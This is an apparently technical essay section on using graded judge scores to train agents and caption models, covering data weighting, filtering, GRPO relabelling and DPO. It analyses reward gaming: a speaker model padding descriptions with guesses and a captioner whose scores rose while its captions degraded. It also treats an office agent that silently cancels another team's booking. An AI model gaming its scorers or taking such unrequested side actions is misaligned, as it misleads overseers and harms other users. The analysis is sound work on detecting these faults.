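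## Using graded scores in training

A scorer that finds a defect in a description can discard the description, give it less weight or correct it. When the defect is an omitted side effect, agents trained under these three options behave very differently.

### What the agent learns from an omission

Suppose a teacher has described many of the office agent's runs as "booked Room B", and that no room was free at the start of any of them. In a share q of the runs, the agent got the room by cancelling another team's booking. In the others, it asked the team first. If π is the probability that the trained agent cancels when someone asks it to "book Room B", the likelihood update maximises

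q · log π + (1 − q) · log(1 − π)

The maximum is at π = q, so the agent learns to cancel exactly as often as it did in those runs, although neither the request nor the description mentions cancelling. For q = 0.4, a scorer that recognises the cancellations can choose between these treatments:

| Treatment of the runs with a cancellation | Cancels after "book Room B" | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 40% | all |
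| Give them a weight of 0.3 | 17% | all |
| Reject them | 0% | 60% |
| Add the cancellation to the description | 0% | all |

The second row follows from the general formula for a weight w,

new rate = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

which gives 0.12/0.72. To bring the rate down to 1%, the weight would have to be about 0.015, which is nearly the same as rejecting the runs.

Rewriting the description is the best treatment in theory because the agent also learns the words for cancelling a booking. But the scorer then has to identify the missing event, so a single number isn't enough. False alarms also do more harm, because rewriting a correct description can add a false claim to the training data, while rejecting it only loses a good pair.

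The table depends on several assumptions:

- **Both kinds of run start in the same states.** If the agent always cancels when no room is free, then q is 1 in those states and any positive weight leaves it at 1. Rejecting the runs leaves the agent with no example of what to do there.
- **The model can match the frequencies and keeps the two descriptions apart.** "Cancelled another team's booking and booked Room B" contains the words "booked Room B", so a real network may carry some of the cancelling over to the plain request.
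- **The agent picks actions at random according to its probabilities.** If it always takes the most likely action, it never cancels at q = 0.4 and always does at q = 0.6.
- **The scorer finds every cancellation.** With the judge from the earlier example, which finds 6 out of 19 side effects and flags 15 of 273 clean runs, rejecting everything it flags lowers the rate only from 40% to 33%.

The table also covers only one round of training. If the agent produces new runs each round, gets the same description for all of them and trains only on those runs, the cancellation rate stays at 40% without weighting. A weight of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a cancellation by 0.3 each round, so the rate drops to 17%, then 6%, then 2%.

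### A cutoff that ignores side effects

Most systems that filter their training data use a cutoff, as AgentHER does. For example, in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro carry out 3,000 invented tasks on websites, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the runs that passed a check. Their filter compares each run with a task set in advance instead of a description, but it still checks whether the text and the run match.

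Gemini is also the judge, and answers four questions about each run:

1. Did the agent go round in circles?
2. Did it take unnecessary actions with unintended side effects?
3. How close was the run to optimal?
4. Did the agent complete the task?

The question about success comes last so that the judge has to consider possible problems first. But only the answer to that question determines whether a run goes into the training data, so a run with a reported side effect is still included if the judge calls it successful.

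The filter kept 2,322 of 2,999 runs. The small model solved 41.5% of 381 WebArena test tasks after training on these, compared with 37.0% after training on all the runs. It also reached 37.0% with only 715 filtered runs. These results show that the filter removes bad data, though the 4.5-point gap is only about 17 tasks. They are little evidence about side effects, because WebArena's automatic checks mostly test for the requested result.

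The judge also gets a hint about what a successful outcome should look like. When Lù and Reddy removed the hints, the verdict changed for 632 of 2,968 runs. In matched sets of 600 tasks, the small model solved 37.8% of the test tasks when the judge had used hints and 35.4% when it hadn't. They call 144 of the changed verdicts false positives that the hints caught, but they also describe these as runs that the judge accepted with hints and rejected without them. They didn't compare the judge with human labels, so we don't know how many of the accepted runs succeeded.

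### Sampling by rating

*OS-Genesis* (2024), a system that builds training runs for agents that operate apps through the screen, keeps its runs and changes how often each one comes up. A reward model gives each run a rating R, and each training step draws run i with probability

P(i) = R_i / (sum of all ratings)

Sampling runs in proportion to their ratings has the same effect, on average, as multiplying each run's loss by its rating, so the formula for weights also applies. Suppose the ratings go from 1 to 5 and every clean booking gets a 5. If the runs with a cancellation get a 3, the agent's cancellation rate drops from 40% to 29%. If they get a 1, it still drops only to 12%. Sampling by rating therefore works better for runs that are merely clumsy than for pairs that teach something harmful, unless the scale includes zero.

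The reward model in *OS-Genesis* receives a short instruction for every step but only the last three screen states. If the office agent went through four more screens to invite its colleagues, the reward model would have to identify the cancellation from an instruction such as "click Delete".

### Scoring runs against one another

A weight of zero or more can reduce how much the agent learns from a cancellation, but can't teach it to avoid cancelling. A score can do that if the training method compares it with an average. Xu and colleagues, who relabel robots' failed runs, use a method of this kind called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Their procedure goes like this:

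1. The robot makes a group of attempts at one command, usually eight. If their average reward is below 0.8, the system picks one of the failures at random.
2. A vision-language model watches the video, with a list of the objects in the scene. It checks for signs of contact, such as whether the gripper closed around something or an object moved.
3. If it finds no contact, it answers "Nothing" and the system doesn't relabel the group. Otherwise, it writes a new instruction of under 20 words.
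4. In a separate query for each attempt, the model compares the first and last frames, lists every object that moved, and judges whether the attempt meets all the requirements of the new instruction. The attempt scores 1, 0 or, if the outcome is unclear, 0.5.
5. The system subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Actions from attempts with a positive result become more likely under the new instruction, and those from attempts with a negative result become less likely.

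The last step makes the value of partial credit depend on the rest of the group. With two successes, one unclear attempt and five failures, the unclear attempt gets +0.44, so the robot learns to repeat it. With six successes, one unclear attempt and one failure, the unclear attempt gets −0.90.

In the room booking example, suppose that a run that includes a cancellation scores 0.3 as a response to "book Room B" and a clean run scores 1. The agent still cancelled 17% of the time when 0.3 was used as a weight. If 0.3 is the reward instead, runs with a cancellation always fall below the average reward, so with enough training the cancellation rate should approach zero.

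However, the robot's judge wouldn't lower the score for a side effect. If the robot puts the tape in the bowl and knocks the green container off the table, the judge should list the container among the objects that moved. But the new instruction doesn't mention the container, so the attempt still scores 1. Like the web pipeline, this system prompts for the relevant information but doesn't use it.

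The checks do seem to help with other faults. In simulation, the method needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO alone to reach the success rate at which GRPO levelled off. Removing any one of the object list, the "Nothing" option or the 0.5 score reduced the gains. On a real robot, success rose from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone, though each figure comes from a single training run. Some false labels still get through. In one published example, the command was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the new label describes the robot pouring out the bottle's contents.

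In another test, Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts while leaving the rewards unchanged. Success on a microwave-closing task fell from 94% to 0%. AgentHER, however, kept almost a third of its gain with random requests, so the damage from wrong labels varies between setups.

The robot system also pairs each attempt with two texts, the original command and the new instruction. If a teacher supplies several descriptions of one run, each has to be good enough on its own. For example, if a run included a cancellation and one of its descriptions is "booked Room B", the agent still learns to cancel when asked to book Room B, even if the other descriptions are complete.

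### Training a model to write better descriptions

Scores can also train the speaker model that writes the descriptions. The most detailed example is a video captioning system by Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *video-SALMONN 2*. An earlier version appeared as Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*. In the 2025 version, training works as follows:

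1. A language model such as GPT-4o splits a reference caption into N "atomic events", each a short statement of something seen or heard.
2. The captioning model writes two captions for the same video.
3. GPT-3.5 compares each caption with the list. It counts the events that are missing, the events that the caption gets wrong, and the events in the caption that aren't on the list.
4. The missing rate is the number of missing events divided by N. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong and invented events divided by N. Their sum is the total error rate.
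5. If the two captions' totals are far enough apart, the one with the lower total becomes the preferred caption and the other the rejected one.

The missing rate is one minus coverage. The hallucination rate divides by the number of events in the reference, whereas one minus support divides by the number of claims in the caption. Adding true but vague sentences therefore doesn't lower the hallucination rate, but it does raise plain support and lower the hallucination cost in *ARGUS*.

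The pairs go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β · log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β · log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the video, y₊ the preferred caption and y₋ the rejected one. π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the start of the round, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred caption becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The graded scores only determine which caption is preferred, so a pair whose totals differ by 24 percentage points counts as much as one whose totals differ by 60.

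Tang and colleagues ran six rounds of up to 1,000 steps, with new pairs and a new frozen copy each time. They also added a term with a weight of 0.1 that keeps the model close to the reference captions. (Both versions print this term with a plus sign, which would make the reference captions less likely. They presumably meant a minus.)

| | Missing | Hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: base model, without sound | 23.3% | 27.4% | 50.7% |
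| 2025: after one round | 13.8% | 19.9% | 33.7% |
| 2025: final model | 10.0% | 12.9% | 22.9% |
| 2024: with sound, before preference training | 26.7% | 26.9% | 53.6% |
| 2024: final model | 6.9% | 6.8% | 13.7% |

The 2025 base model couldn't process audio, and on average 6.1 of the 34.2 events in a test video involve sound, so part of its improvement comes from adding sound. The change between the first round and the final model is a fairer measure of preference training, with hallucinations falling by 7.0 percentage points and omissions by 3.8. The 2024 model could already process audio before its preference training, and its total error rate still fell by 40 points. For captions of short intervals within a video, it fell by only 20 points, from 64.0% to 43.6%. The two final models aren't directly comparable because they started from different base models and the 2024 one had an extra stage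 of training.

Three checks suggest that the 2025 captions really did improve:

- People chose between 180 pairs of captions from four models, and their ranking matched the ranking by total error. The final model's rating implies that people would prefer its captions to GPT-4o's about 69% of the time.
- GPT-4o answered 65.9% of a set of questions about videos correctly when it read only the final model's captions, and 64.3% when it read its own.
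- With a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge in the first round, the total error was again 33.7% when GPT-3.5 did the testing. At least in that round, the model hadn't just learned the quirks of one judge.

The events all have equal weight, which would be a problem for descriptions of agents. The description "opened the calendar, searched for rooms, found none free, booked Room B and invited five colleagues" omits only the cancellation, one of six events, so its total error is 17%. "Cancelled another team's booking of Room B, booked it and invited five colleagues" omits three events, so its total is 50%. The 33-point difference is larger than any round of the 2025 training required, so a speaker model trained this way would learn to prefer the description without the cancellation. With the weights used earlier for side effects, the totals would be 56% and 0%, and the preference would be reversed.

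### Gaming the score

A speaker model can improve its coverage by writing more, even if the additions are guesses. The total error rate counts a missing event and an invented one equally. If the model assigns probability p to an event, mentioning it has a 1 − p chance of being an error and omitting it has a p chance, so mentioning it gives the lower expected error whenever p is above 0.5. For example, if agents that cancel a booking notify the other team 60% of the time, a speaker model that can't determine from the log whether they did so minimizes its expected error by always reporting that they did.

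Penalizing an invented event h times as heavily as a missing one raises the break-even probability to h/(1 + h), or 0.75 for h = 3. A length penalty also raises it. If every claim incurs c times the penalty for an error, and the two kinds of error incur the same penalty, including a claim improves the expected score only if p is above (1 + c)/2. But with equal weights, the length penalty discourages mentioning the cancellation as much as mentioning the opening of the calendar, so it needs to be combined with weights for side effects.

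A score that penalizes only false claims rewards models for saying little. In the 2025 *ARGUS* comparison of ten models, VideoLLaMA 2 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 8.9%, but left out 56.8% of the events. Some filler counts toward neither rate. For example, one caption from the 2024 final model ends by praising the video's "comprehensive and engaging recap", which is neither a missing event nor an invented one.

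The 2024 version also includes a measured case of a model that got better scores while its captions got worse. Tang and colleagues counted captions with certain unnatural patterns, such as section headings that keep reappearing in the middle of the text:

| Round of preference training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural captions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 12.0% |

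Scores sometimes stayed high even when these patterns appeared. Tang and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to AI judges whose feedback didn't match what people want. Scores improved fastest without the term for reference captions, but the captions also broke down sooner.

The system did measure repetition, and gave it its own threshold because repeated phrases made up 36.0% of the words in a caption before preference training. In the first round, the preferred caption had to be less repetitive than the rejected one, and in later rounds it could be at most one percentage point worse. Training reduced repetition to 1.4% in the final model, but a fault that the selection rule didn't cover became more common.

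To repair the damage, Tang and colleagues stopped after six rounds and had the model caption a large collection of videos. They removed captions with the known patterns and used the remaining 180,000 to retrain the model from a version that had not yet learned from preferences. They found no unnatural captions after that, but they counted only patterns they already knew to look for.

Requiring a larger difference between two captions' total errors protects against random mistakes by the judge. Suppose two captions are equally good, and the judge's total for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their totals will differ by at least 5 points, the threshold in the first round, 72% of the time. They will differ by at least 23 points, the threshold in the last four rounds of the 2025 version, only 10% of the time. But a larger threshold doesn't help if the judge always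 overlooks the same kind of omission.

People have to read some of the descriptions to catch errors like that, preferably after every round. Someone reading 50 captions would have expected to find about one unnatural caption after round 6 and six after round 7. Finding rarer faults takes a larger sample. If someone reads 300 randomly chosen descriptions alongside their logs and finds no omitted side effects, the true rate of omissions could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). For the office agent, the omissions might all be in runs where no room was free.

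### One number or several

Separate scores are most useful when defects need different corrections. The scorer should add a missing cancellation, delete an invented notification or unsupported motive, and narrow a claim that is too broad. A description that omits the step of opening the calendar can stay as it is. All of these descriptions could have the same overall score, and a training system given only that score could only adjust how much weight each description gets.

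Adding scores together also lets fewer errors of one kind offset more errors of another. Under the total error rate, a caption that misses 10% of the events and invents 30% scores better than one that misses 40% and invents 25%. Its total is 25 points lower, enough to make it the preferred caption in every round, although it contains more false claims. Both rates fell in the video experiments, so this doesn't seem to have done much harm there. It could matter more for a teacher's descriptions, where a single invented reason may change what the agent learns.

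However, requiring a description to win on every score discards usable pairs. If the scores are independent and there are no ties, one description in a random pair beats the other on every score half the time when there are two scores, but only one time in eight when there are four. Allowing a small loss on some scores, as the video system does for repetition, keeps more pairs.

A single score is enough when the only task is to choose between descriptions that have no serious defects. A reasonable design would therefore set a separate cutoff for each defect that makes a label wrong, such as an omitted side effect or an invented event, and then rank the descriptions that pass by a single score.

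A strict cutoff also requires a judge that can measure the defect. When most of a judge's flags are false alarms, as they are for side effects, it makes more sense for a person to review the flagged runs than to reject them all. In the example with 21 flagged runs, the review would take little work, and the person could correct the six real omissions. Lù and Reddy could use their judge's unused answer about side effects to choose runs for review.
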